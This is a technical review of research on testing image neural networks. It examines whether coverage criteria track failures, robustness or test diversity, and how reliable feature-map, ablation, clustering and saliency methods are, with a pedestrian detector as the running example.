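Under most criteria, adding tests to a suite never lowers its coverage. The number of failures also tends to rise, because each new test might fail. Among suites of different sizes, coverage and failures will therefore increase together even if the criterion is useless for finding faults.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, checked how much of the early result size could explain. They started from 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and added either 5,000 adversarial examples or 5,000 more ordinary photographs. A revised version of the study, *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective*, repeats this with handwritten digits. The table shows k-multisection coverage:

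| Test suite | ResNet-20, photographs | LeNet-5, digits |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 ordinary images | 58.53% | 61.53% |
| The same plus 5,000 adversarial examples | 63.83% | 65.87% |
| The same plus 5,000 more ordinary images | 64.50% | 68.77% |

The ordinary images raised coverage more than the adversarial images did. An experimenter who had tested only the adversarial images would have attributed the increase to their ability to cause mistakes.

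In their evaluation of NLC, the criterion based on how widely a layer's activations spread, Yuan and colleagues separated size from variety. They compared the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 with 10,000 near-copies of just 100 of them, which they made by adding faint random noise, and with 100,000 such near-copies. For ResNet50, a large image network, the suites raised coverage above the level already reached by the training data as follows:

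| Criterion | 10,000 different images | 10,000 copies of 100 images | 100,000 copies of 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 2.15% | 2.52% | 4.54% |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 100 | 8.52% | 26.96% | 28.37% |
| Distance surprise, new buckets | 489 | 831 | 3,478 |
| NLC | 1.03 | 0.05 | 0.47 |

Multisection coverage rose three times as much for noisy copies of 100 images as for 10,000 different images. NLC was the only criterion in the table that ranked the real test images first. Yuan and colleagues found a similar pattern with BigGAN, a network that generates images of a requested class. A suite of 3,200 requests across all ten classes had an NLC of 654, compared with 281 for 16,000 requests limited to five classes. Neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 was higher for the larger, narrower suite, at 82.9% against 79.7%.

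One way to avoid the size problem is to compare suites of equal size and use the share of failures instead of their number. Chen, Yan and colleagues did this for nine combinations of network and dataset, including photographs, steering and spoken words. They built suites of 100, 500 or 1,000 inputs by mixing ordinary and adversarial inputs in random proportions, with 500 suites for each size and each method of attack. None of the five neuron-based criteria generally had even a moderate positive correlation with the share of wrong answers, although strong-activation coverage came closest. Likelihood surprise coverage had moderate to extremely strong correlations in more than half of the combinations. Usman and colleagues compared criteria with their own measuring tool and also concluded that many neuron-based criteria are insensitive to a suite's ability to detect defects.

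### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

Surprise coverage had the best result of any criterion in this equal-size comparison, but the second confound may explain it. The mixed suites differed mainly in their share of adversarial inputs. These inputs cause mistakes and produce activations far from those of the training data, so a suite with more of them should have both more failures and more surprise. Surprise coverage could therefore track the share of adversarial inputs without responding to the mistakes themselves.

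Yuan and colleagues devised a good control for this. They applied adversarial alterations to 1,000 test images but kept only alterations that left the network's answers unchanged. The resulting images were unusual but caused no new mistakes. If a criterion responds to mistakes, these images should add less coverage than the 10,000 ordinary test images. The table gives the results for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, using the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) and projected gradient descent (PGD):

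| Criterion | Ordinary test images | CW, answers changed | CW, answers unchanged | PGD, answers changed | PGD, answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary coverage | 0% | 3.94% | 3.33% | 13.83% | 0% |
| Strong-activation coverage | 0% | 2.73% | 2.30% | 23.22% | 0% |
| Distance surprise, new buckets | 146 | 336 | 0 | 785 | 463 |
| NLC | 1.0 | 2.4 | 0.13 | 22.9 | 0.20 |

With the Carlini-Wagner attack, 1,000 harmless images raised boundary coverage almost as much as a far larger set of harmful ones. Distance surprise was similarly misleading with PGD. These results are direct evidence that both criteria can be high for unusual inputs that reveal no new fault. Neuron coverage rose less for the adversarial examples (0.90% and 1.43%) than for ordinary test images (2.15%), so it did not identify even the suites made up entirely of failures.

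Suite size also affects this comparison. Yuan and colleagues made the harmful examples from the 50,000 training images, so that only the alteration would be new, and nearly all of the attacks succeeded. The harmful suites therefore had about five times as many images as the ordinary one. Yuan and colleagues also ran PGD on the 10,000 test images, which made the suites close in size, and NLC was still 8.6 for the harmful suite and 1.0 for the ordinary one. So size does not explain NLC's response to harmful examples. It may have made NLC look better on the harmless examples, because the ordinary suite was ten times as large as the harmless one and NLC, as they compute it, never falls when tests are added.

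Li, Ma and colleagues had suspected something similar in 2019 in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. They found adversarial examples throughout the space that the criteria divide up, and natural images were very sparse in it. If natural images leave most of the small divisions empty, almost any altered image can land in a new one, whether or not the network's answer changes.

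An unusual activation can still be a good reason to inspect an image. The first image of reflective clothing given to a pedestrian detector may well produce one. But the detector could also miss a person behind a parked car while every activation stays within its usual range, and a novelty-based criterion would give a tester no reason to include that image.

Surprise coverage also has practical problems. Chen, Yan and colleagues found no guidance on setting the limits of its range for a new network. On the advice of the criterion's inventors, they used the lowest and highest surprise among all their test inputs. These limits depend on the pool of tests, so the same suite could get a different score if the pool changed. Chen, Yan and colleagues also list unstable performance as a weakness of the surprise criteria. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, likelihood surprise gave the Carlini-Wagner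 examples a score of zero, apparently because some activations were so large that the calculation produced infinite values.

### How many kinds of input a suite contains

Coverage might measure a suite's variety better than the share of its tests that fail. Yan, Chen and colleagues examined this in the revised version of the equal-size study, using ten combinations of network and dataset, including one for text. They measured variety by the number of classes in a suite. They also added importance-driven coverage, which counts the combinations of activity levels that the tests produce in the neurons most relevant to the network's decisions.

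The two families of criteria complemented each other. Surprise coverage rose with the share of wrong answers but showed no clear positive relation to the number of classes. The neuron-based criteria (neuron coverage, top-k, k-multisection and importance-driven coverage) rose with the number of classes. They correlated positively with wrong answers in suites limited to a tenth of the classes, but not in suites that contained every class. Yan, Chen and colleagues therefore recommend the neuron-based criteria for generating tests from seeds of only a few classes, and describe their conclusions as more positive than those of earlier studies.

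This is evidence in favour of coverage, but it is of limited use for a pedestrian detector. With labelled data, a tester can count classes without looking inside the network. A pedestrian detector also has only one class that matters, and a tester needs variety within that class, such as people who are seated, partly hidden, in costume or carrying a ladder. The study does not show whether coverage also rises with this kind of variety.

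Some coverage criteria measure variety without using the tested network's activations. In input-space coverage, a second network compresses each input into a few numbers, and the tester counts which combinations of these numbers the suite contains. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) reports that the version by Dola, Dwyer and Soffa correlates strongly with fault detection. This supports the general idea of covering a domain systematically, but it doesn't support counting neurons, because input-space coverage would be the same for any network given the same inputs.

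### Robustness and retraining

A developer may care more about the network that comes out of testing than about the failures in a suite. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 25 networks to read digits or classify photographs. They attacked each one with three methods and retrained it separately on the examples from each attack, for a total of 100 networks. For every network they computed eight coverage measures on the standard test images, along with two kinds of robustness measure: the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change, and the CLEVER score, which estimates the smallest alteration that can change the network's answer.

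They compared the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation. It takes every pair of networks and checks whether the one with higher coverage is also the more robust:

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Between neuron coverage and the CLEVER scores, τ was between −0.16 and −0.29. A τ of −0.29 means that, ignoring ties, the network with higher coverage is less robust in about 65% of pairs. Neuron coverage had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. The only positive correlation, between strong-activation coverage and the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10, was weak.

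This part of the study varies the network and keeps the tests fixed, whereas a tester usually has one network and wants to know which suite is better. Networks also differ in neuron count and activation size, which affect coverage for reasons unrelated to robustness. In a second analysis, closer to the tester's situation, Dong, Liu and colleagues measured how much the adversarial examples added to coverage and how much more robust each network became after retraining on them. They found no correlation between the two for any criterion, except a negative one for top-k coverage on CIFAR-10. But both robustness measures concern small alterations, so the study doesn't show whether coverage is related to mistakes on ordinary but unfamiliar images.

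In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) retrained eight networks on tests from coverage-guided tools and from standard attacks. The coverage-guided tests usually involved larger, visible alterations. Retraining on them protected a network against similar alterations but not against PGD, one of the standard attacks, and retraining on PGD examples did not protect it against the coverage-guided tests. Most of the coverage criteria also correlated with one another, as in Dong, Liu and colleagues' study. High scores on several criteria are therefore weaker evidence than they look, because the scores partly measure the same thing.

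Yang, Shi and colleagues replicated this work in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, with a larger network and a set of satellite images in addition to the original material. They built up the training data in stages:

1. Split the training images into groups, and alter the first group at random, for example by rotating or blurring the images.
2. Keep each altered image that the network misclassifies and that raises coverage, and add it to the training set.
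3. Repeat this with the next group, so that each training set contains the previous one and covers at least as many neurons.
4. Retrain the original network on each of these sets, and measure its quality.

The study used eleven measures of quality, all based on how the network handles adversarial examples, and none improved steadily as coverage increased. Steady improvement is a demanding standard, since retraining involves chance and a single dip is enough to break the rise. But each training set was also at least as large as the one before, and more data should have helped, so the comparison was biased in favour of coverage.

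Yang and colleagues then retrained networks on misclassified images that raised coverage and, separately, on misclassified images that did not. The difference was not statistically significant for any of the eleven measures. The p-values ranged from 0.079 to 0.487, where a p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two kinds of image were equally useful. This result does not prove that they are equally useful, and a larger experiment might find a small difference. It agrees with Pavlitskaya and colleagues' finding that a coverage condition brought no significant gain from retraining a person detector.

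In a separate comparison, Yang and colleagues retrained networks either on images from coverage-guided tools or on adversarial examples from standard attacks. Retraining significantly lowered their accuracy on unaltered images (p = 0.002), so a developer who retrained a person detector on such images would have to check that it still found people in normal scenes.

### Choosing which images to use

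A fleet of cars can record far more images than people can label. If testers could use a network's internal activity to identify the images it is likely to get wrong, they could label far fewer images, even if that activity didn't support any claim about safety.

Huang, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing*, score an image by how much the network's activations change when they alter the image slightly:

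score(x) = sum over neurons of |activation for x − activation for the altered x|

To save time, the method adds up the changes in activation for only the 10% of neurons that react most strongly on a sample of the data. Suppose two neurons respond to an image with 0.4 and 0.5, and to a slightly blurred copy with 0.3 and 0.3. The score is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. An image whose activations stay the same scores 0, and the method ranks it last.

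When Huang, Bu and colleagues selected 5% of a pool of altered digits in this way, the network misclassified 81.8% of the selection. They reported a 20% advantage over other methods, including random selection, neuron coverage, multisection coverage, path coverage and distance surprise. The pool may have favoured their method, since they created it with rotations, blurring and similar changes, and the score uses changes of the same sort. Still, the result suggests that activations contain information about likely mistakes and that a coverage count is a poor way to extract it. However, the share of mistakes doesn't reflect their variety. A selection of 500 digits that all fail for the same reason would score 100% but show a developer only one weakness.

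Surprise has also worked well as a guide to retraining. *Guiding the retraining of convolutional neural networks against adversarial inputs* (Durán, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues, 2022) compared ordering the training inputs by neuron coverage, by likelihood surprise, by distance surprise and at random, using German traffic signs and photographs of natural scenes. Ordering by surprise and starting from the network's existing weights gave the best combination of accuracy, data use and time. All the adversarial inputs came from a single attack, and the test set was half ordinary images and half inputs from that attack. The study therefore supports using surprise to choose training data against a known attack. This use needs only a surprise value for each image, whereas surprise coverage also needs buckets and an upper limit.

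### The case against NLC

NLC passed every comparison that Yuan and colleagues set up. In searches that started from 1,000 test images, the alterations selected by NLC also caused failures at a higher rate than those selected by the other criteria or at random. The random search, like the others, kept its altered images and altered them again, so a build-up of changes over many rounds cannot explain the difference. This makes it a better control than most in earlier experiments on test generation.

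Kim and colleagues accept the design of that experiment but reject much of the rest. (Two of them, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had helped to invent surprise coverage, one of the criteria that NLC outperformed.) Their first objection is that adding tests can lower NLC. If two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, the mean is 0 and the variance is

(10² + 10²) / 2 = 100

If the tester adds two tests with activations of +5 and −5, the variance falls:

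(10² + 10² + 5² + 5²) / 4 = 62.5

The larger suite contains every test in the smaller one and may include important boundary cases, but its score is lower. Yuan and colleagues update the score only when it increases, so the same four tests can get different final scores depending on their order. If +10 and −10 come first, the score is 100 and the other two tests don't change it. If +5 and −5 come first, the score is 25, and it rises to 62.5 when the other two are added.

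Kim and colleagues tested how much input order affects NLC by shuffling standard test sets 20 times and recalculating it for three networks. On CIFAR-10, the lowest value was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest. On ImageNet, the gap was between 7.46% and 10.42%. A variation of 10% makes a single reported figure imprecise, but it would not overturn most of Yuan and colleagues' rankings. For example, their scores for real images and noisy copies differ by a factor of two or more. Some of the rankings for BigGAN are less secure. On ImageNet, halving the number of requests per class lowered NLC by only 8%, which is within the range that shuffling produced on other networks.

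Another objection is that summing absolute covariances discards the pattern that NLC is supposed to capture. Take two layers of three neurons, where every neuron has a variance of 4. In the first layer, neurons 1 and 2 have a covariance of 1, as do neurons 2 and 3, while neurons 1 and 3 have a covariance of 0. In the second, neurons 1 and 3 have a covariance of 2, and neuron 2 is independent of both. Each covariance appears twice in the covariance matrix, so the total is 12 + 4 = 16 for both layers. Dividing by the matrix's nine entries gives both an NLC of 16/9.

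Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume that the activations fill. The determinant is 56 for the first layer and 48 for the second. A serious weakness of this measure is that it is zero whenever one neuron never varies, such as a ReLU neuron that stays at zero, or whenever a suite has no more tests than the layer has neurons. Kim and colleagues call it a promising direction and not a complete solution.

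Yuan and colleagues also found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of NLC on every network and dataset they tried, which may explain part of NLC's success. Their neuron counts include the output layer, so the last layer is probably the one that produces the class scores. An attack that changes the network's answer has to change those scores, while an alteration that doesn't change the answer can have little effect on them. NLC could therefore separate harmful alterations from harmless ones largely on the basis of the network's output, which a tester can examine without any coverage criterion. Comparing NLC with the spread of the class scores alone would settle this.

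### Finding a fair yardstick for coverage

In the most far-reaching objection, Kim and colleagues reject the two assumptions Yuan and colleagues used to judge the criteria. These were that a more diverse suite should have higher coverage and that a suite with more failures should too.

They argue that diversity depends on who is comparing the images. Two pictures that look the same to a person can produce very different activations, and a suite can be diverse and still omit most ordinary cases. As a counterexample, they compared histograms of activations for the full CIFAR-10 test set with those for noisy copies of 100 images. The histograms were very close when the 100 images were chosen at random, but almost 200 times as far apart when the images came from a single cluster. This shows that 100 random images can have nearly the same average activity as the full 10,000, as one would expect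 of a random sample. It is weaker evidence that the copies are as diverse as the full set, because averages can match even when most of the individual cases are missing.

The argument about failures is stronger. In ordinary software, a single test that triggers a bug may execute only a small part of the program, while a large suite that passes may execute nearly all of it. This doesn't make statement coverage a defective metric. By the same reasoning, a suite of only adversarial examples need not have high coverage.

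Kim and colleagues also dispute the claim that harmless alterations make poor tests, arguing that they push images towards the point where the network's answer changes. They checked this with 101 mutants, networks containing a deliberately introduced fault that imitates a developer's mistake. The ordinary CIFAR-10 test images exposed 44 mutants, and the altered images exposed 46. The difference is tiny, but it contradicts the assumption that the altered images must be the weaker suite.

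If this critique is right, it weakens both the favourable and the unfavourable studies. DeepGauge's adversarial examples and NLC's correct rankings would no longer show that their criteria work. The low correlations that Chen, Yan and colleagues found would also be weaker evidence against coverage criteria, as would the finding by Harel-Canada and colleagues that higher neuron coverage went with fewer detected defects. A criterion might measure how thoroughly a suite exercises a network without predicting what share of the suite's tests will fail.

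This defence is of little help to a safety engineer, because the confidence argument that Burton and colleagues describe needs a demonstrable link between a measurement and the network's performance. If coverage need not track failures, someone has to show that high coverage has some other observable consequence. Kim and colleagues still say that a criterion's main purpose is to ensure that a suite can detect most of the faults that would otherwise appear in use, and they recommend testing criteria against many kinds of real or artificial fault. They also suggest building a series of suites, each containing the previous one, and checking how coverage responds as the suites get stronger. They object to treating one suite's failure rate as the coverage it ought to have.

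No comprehensive collection of real faults in neural networks exists yet, so researchers must test this question with mutants. Even a criterion that detected every mutant might miss one important kind of weakness. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that high coverage means the tests exercised many of the features the network learned in training, and that a suite can achieve this by sharing the training data's biases. If neither the training images nor the test images include a person in a wheelchair, the network may have no neuron that responds to one, and the coverage score will not reveal the gap.

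## Experiments that examine or alter feature maps

A coverage score summarizes a network's internal activity in one number, which has not reliably predicted the network's mistakes. Researchers can also study feature maps one at a time. They look at which parts of an image a map responds to, or they remove part of the image or the map itself and record what changes. These experiments can suggest a specific weakness, such as a detector's dependence on people's legs, which a tester can then check on new images.

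### Hiding the legs of pedestrians

In their 2019 experiment, Burton and colleagues used a pedestrian detector based on SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, which they trained on CityPersons. It had to find people even when they were partly hidden. They worked in three steps:

1. They displayed the network's feature maps and looked for ones that responded to the lower body.
2. In 383 test images from Munich, they covered the lower half of every person the detector had found.
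3. For each selected map, they counted how often it was active in the lower half of the box, with and without the mask.

A map counts as active if

average activation in the lower half of the box > average activation over the whole map

If a map averages 0.2 over the whole image and 0.6 over someone's legs, it is active. If the mask brings the second figure down to 0.1, it is not. The ten reported maps were active in the following shares of cases:

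| Part of the network | Map number | Lower body visible | Lower body masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module 5, 3 × 3 filters | 108 | 80.68% | 25.0% |
| Module 5, pooled output | 236 | 84.81% | 25.0% |
| Module 6, squeeze layer | 5 | 81.62% | 14.67% |
| Module 6, 3 × 3 filters | 72 | 84.63% | 5.0% |
| Module 6, combined output | 264 | 84.63% | 25.0% |
| Module 7, 3 × 3 filters | 74 | 80.29% | 19.67% |
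| Module 7, combined output | 266 | 80.29% | 17.67% |
| Module 8, combined output | 20 | 85.3% | 18.33% |
| Module 8, combined output | 165 | 80.52% | 21.67% |
| Module 9, squeeze layer | 49 | 80.95% | 20.5% |

These ten entries probably come from only seven filters. A SqueezeNet module's combined output lists the maps of its 1 × 1 filters before those of its 3 × 3 filters. In the standard design, module 6 has 192 filters of each size, so map 264 of the combined output is map 72 of the 3 × 3 filters (192 + 72 = 264). The same arithmetic links the two entries for module 7 and the two for module 5. For module 6, the two unmasked figures agree, as they should, but the masked figures are 5% and 25%, a difference Burton and colleagues do not explain. The masked percentages are all multiples of 1/600 and the unmasked ones are not, so the two columns were probably calculated from different numbers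 of people. The individual figures are therefore less reliable than the general drop.

That drop is more than 55 percentage points for every map, far too much for chance. It shows that these maps depend on what is visible in the lower half of the box, usually a pair of legs, but not that they respond to legs in particular. A map's value at any position depends on the patch of the image around it, so covering that patch removes whatever the map was responding to. A map for vertical edges, which also responds to lamp posts, could produce the same figures. Masking the upper half of the body, or an equally large piece of wall, would have been a useful control.

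Burton and colleagues do not say which images they used to find the maps. If they used the same Munich images, the unmasked figures are somewhat too high, because they would have selected maps that happened to do well on those images. With several hundred people, that effect amounts to a few points and cannot explain the drop. A more serious limitation is that others among SqueezeNet's roughly 3,000 feature maps may respond to heads and shoulders, and those maps may be enough to detect a person.

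The experiment measured activations, and Burton and colleagues do not report how many people the detector missed with the masks in place. Even if it had missed many, the masks themselves could have been the cause. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that hiding a small part of an image can make a convolutional network output the wrong class whichever part is hidden, apparently because the network reacts to the pattern of the mask. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), grey masks did less harm than black ones, and removing random patches reduced accuracy faster than removing the most important regions first.

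Photographs in which real objects hide people's legs avoid this problem. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* used 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities, with labels for whether each of 17 points on the body was visible. Across its eight detectors, the miss rate was about 21 percentage points higher when a point on the lower body was hidden, compared with 12 for the upper body and 5 for the head. The detectors also missed people more often when their legs were straight and close together, which also suggests that the shape of the legs matters. But the size of the effect varied between detectors. At the same confidence threshold, the miss rate for people with a hidden left ankle was 31.7 points higher for one detector and 8.8 points higher for another. People with hidden ankles often have more of their body hidden too, so the ankle may not be the cause. *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian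 Detectability* (2022) found that three other detectors got steadily worse as more of the body was hidden, whether or not the head was visible.

So it is plausible that many detectors depend on legs, but the 2019 experiment does not establish that its own detector does. Burton and colleagues argue instead that counting the errors on partly hidden people does not show what caused each one. They therefore treat the result as evidence against the claim that an ordinary test dataset can find the relevant faults.

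This argument is sound for a single overall score. It is weaker against test results sorted by body part, since *Beyond Overall Accuracy* found the dependence on legs without looking inside any network. But that required labels for 17 points on every person. A tester has to know which labels are worth collecting, and feature maps can help with that choice.

### Matching maps to concepts

Searching thousands of maps by eye is slow and subjective. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the search with Broden, a collection of images with labels for about 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials and colours. Their method treats every feature map as if it were trying to outline each concept:

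1. Run all the images through the network and find the threshold that the map exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
2. Enlarge the map to the size of the image and mark the region above the threshold.
3. Compare this region with the labelled region for each concept, adding up the pixels over all images:

IoU = pixels in both regions / pixels in either region

IoU stands for "intersection over union". The map counts as a detector for the concept with the highest IoU if that IoU is above 0.04, which is a low threshold. Suppose legs take up 1,000 pixels, the map marks 500, and 100 pixels are in both regions. The IoU is 100/1,400, or 0.07, so the map can count as a leg detector even though 80% of the region it marks is outside the legs.

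The labels are better than this example suggests. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for maps that people could interpret, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37%. Bau and colleagues also replaced the 256 maps of the last convolutional layer with random mixtures of all of them. A matching change in the following layer would keep the network's outputs the same, but the number of concepts that had a matching map fell by 80%. Single maps therefore match human concepts far more often than arbitrary mixtures do. The experiment also shows that a network can work equally well without such maps, so failing to find a leg map does not show that a detector ignores legs.

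*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the threshold of 0.04 as surprisingly low and unexplained, and notes that few maps exceed it even in the network with the most detectors. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. This answers the criticism for comparisons between networks, but the criticism still applies to a claim that a particular map detects legs. The method also cannot find a concept that is missing from the image collection.

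In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 ways of scoring how well a label describes a unit. They removed half of a concept's labels at random, or added wrong ones, and checked whether the score fell as it should. Only five scoring rules passed, including intersection over union (IoU). The common practice of looking only at the images that most strongly activate a unit failed. If a unit responds to dogs and cats, all of its top images show an animal, so "animal" scores as well as "pet". In their example, IoU gives "animal" 0.5 and "pet" 1. Relying on top images could also lead to a map for vertical edges being labelled "legs", if those images all happened to show people. Oikarinen and colleagues also recommend finding a label with one set of images and testing it with another.

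Concept analysis looks for a concept in several maps at once. For example, a researcher collects images with and without visible legs, records a layer's activations, and fits a weighted sum that separates the two groups. If the sum also separates new images, the layer contains information about legs, even if no single map does. The researcher can then shift the activations slightly in the direction of these weights and check whether the score for "person" rises. Without this second step, the analysis shows that the information is present but not whether the network uses it.

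Some concepts, such as people in wheelchairs, may have too few labelled images to test whether a neuron responds to them. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) instead uses a text-to-image model to generate pictures of each concept. A neuron's label gets a high score if pictures of that concept activate the neuron more strongly than pictures of other concepts do. The check therefore depends on the quality of the generated pictures.

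### Switching maps off

Researchers can test whether a network uses a map by setting its activations to zero and checking whether the answers change, as Xie and colleagues did with the neurons on critical decision paths. The usual name for this is ablation. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to check whether the units that are easiest to interpret are also the most important. They measured how strongly a unit prefers one class:

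selectivity = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

Here m₁ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and m₂ is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for buses and 0.1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8.

Selectivity was a poor predictor of how much damage ablating a feature map would do. The correlation between the two was 0.095 in a network that classifies digits and −0.428 in one trained on CIFAR-10, where ablating more selective maps tended to do less damage. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods based on highly selective units may be misleading. They acknowledged that they had measured selectivity for whole classes, and that the result might not hold for features such as a leg or a wheel.

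Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. They switched off a unit that responds to beds in a version of AlexNet that classifies 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, switching off the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Taking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates these figures, because some class will do badly by chance, but chance would not explain why the worst-affected classes usually matched what the unit responded to. Switching off the ten units that mattered most for a class lowered its accuracy by more than 40%, whereas switching off random units made almost no difference.

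The two studies are compatible, and Zhou and colleagues confirmed the earlier finding for overall accuracy. Their reply is more useful to a safety engineer, because a small group's dependence on a few maps is the kind of weakness that an average hides.

An ablation that has no effect is hard to interpret. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that several units may carry the same information, so that removing one does nothing, and that ablation reveals little about whether the network needed to learn such units. The replacement value also matters. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing a map at its average did more damage than setting it to zero. To avoid ablation, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), they found that less selective networks were more robust to corrupted images.

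Burton and colleagues could have followed up with an ablation experiment, switching off the seven filters and counting the people the pedestrian detector then missed. A sharp increase in misses among people with only their legs visible would have been good evidence that the detector uses these filters' feature maps to recognise legs.

### Grouping failures by their heatmaps

Engineers often begin with a pile of failures and no suspicion about the cause. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, developed a tool called HUDD for this situation. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that also underlies path coverage, to divide the score for the network's answer among its neurons. The procedure is:

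1. For every image the network got wrong, compute the relevance of each neuron in a layer. This produces a heatmap.
2. Measure the distance between every two heatmaps.
3. Start with each image in its own cluster and keep merging similar clusters. A standard rule picks the number of clusters at which further splitting brings little benefit.
4. Have an engineer look at a few images from each cluster and work out what they have in common.
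5. Pick unlabelled images whose heatmaps are close to a cluster, label them, and retrain the network on them.

Fahmy and colleagues tried HUDD on six networks, most of them for monitoring drivers. A network that classifies the direction of a driver's gaze made 5,371 errors, which HUDD sorted into 16 clusters. Inspecting five images from each cluster would cover 80 images, or 1.5% of the total.

A simulator had produced the images for four of the networks, so Fahmy and colleagues knew the exact head angle, eye opening and other such quantities. For three of these networks, they could also list risky values beforehand, such as the border between two gaze directions. They counted a cluster as explained if one of the listed quantities varied at most half as much within the cluster as among all the failures, and if its average was close to a risky value. By these criteria, they explained 13 of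 15 clusters for gaze direction, 15 of 17 for head position, and 8 of 14 for closed eyes. However, for most quantities "close" meant within a quarter of the distance between two neighbouring risky values. Half of the range is that close to a risky value, so some clusters would qualify by chance, and a comparison with randomly formed clusters would show how many.

The two unexplained clusters for head position are more persuasive. The people in these images had visible white teeth, which did not occur in the training images, and nobody had listed teeth as a risk. This is a good example of the unforeseen risks the method is meant to find, although Fahmy and colleagues offered teeth only as a plausible cause and did not test it separately.

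Retraining on the selected images raised the accuracy of the head-position network from 44.1% to 68.1%. Retraining on the same number of randomly chosen images raised it to 66.3%, so most of the gain came from having more data. Across the six networks, HUDD beat the better of two simple alternatives by 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points.

Clustering failures may not require data from inside the tested network. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Automated Debugging and Repair* (Fahmy, 2023) describes a successor to HUDD that does it without any. In a comparison of many such procedures, the one that worked best for rare kinds of failure used VGG16, a general-purpose image network, to describe the images. Another successor uses a simulator to state the conditions for failure as explicit rules, which an engineer can check more easily than a set of similar pictures.

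### How far to trust the pictures

A heatmap can look convincing but contain little information about the network that produced it. Saliency maps, the most common kind, highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered for an answer. The simplest version computes how much the answer's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided backpropagation does the same but discards negative values as it works back through the layers, which gives a cleaner picture. Grad-CAM highlights larger regions by adding up the final feature maps, weighted by their influence on the score.

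Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards. If a saliency map explains what the network has learned, it should change completely when this is done. Simple gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed this test, but the maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that they memorised the training images and did no better than guessing on others. Some methods still highlighted the shape of the digit in the image. An edge detector, which involves no network, produced pictures very similar to those from some saliency methods. A saliency map may therefore highlight a pedestrian's legs only because legs have clear outlines.

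Defenders of saliency maps have questioned the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the task can influence the map independently of the weights, and reports that guided backpropagation did as well as the simple version on tasks designed to remove this influence. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the backward calculation unmodified responded to random weights. The problem therefore concerns certain methods, not saliency maps in general.

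HUDD uses layer-wise relevance propagation, one of the doubtful methods. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), this method still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of the network had been given random weights. This may matter less for HUDD, which compares heatmaps from inner layers, but it would be worthwhile to test HUDD on a network with random weights. The same test would be worthwhile for the masking experiment. That experiment reads activations directly, so it avoids the criticism of saliency maps, but an untrained SqueezeNet also has filters that respond to edges. If some of the untrained network's maps responded just as strongly to the mask, the drop would not be evidence of anything the trained network had learned.

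Feature visualisation starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to increase a unit's activation, until an image emerges that is supposed to show what the unit detects. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to the network can make this image show anything, even the Mona Lisa. They added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from the artificial images produced during visualisation. The altered unit responds to photographs as before, but a different unit determines its activation when the input is an artificial image. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method gave all 512 units in a layer nearly the same visualisation and left accuracy unchanged. An outside inspector therefore cannot rely on feature visualisations if the developer has a reason to hide something.

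Ordinary networks have a milder form of the problem. Geirhos and colleagues generated visualisations of the classes in an unmanipulated network and compared the activations these produced with those produced by real photographs. In the first two-thirds of the layers, a visualisation of a class resembled photographs of that class about as little as it resembled photographs of other classes. They also proved that one can infer very little about a unit's response to other inputs from the input that activates it most, unless one already knows a lot about the unit. For example, a unit that responds most strongly to an image of a leg may respond almost as strongly to lamp posts, or it may respond to nothing else.

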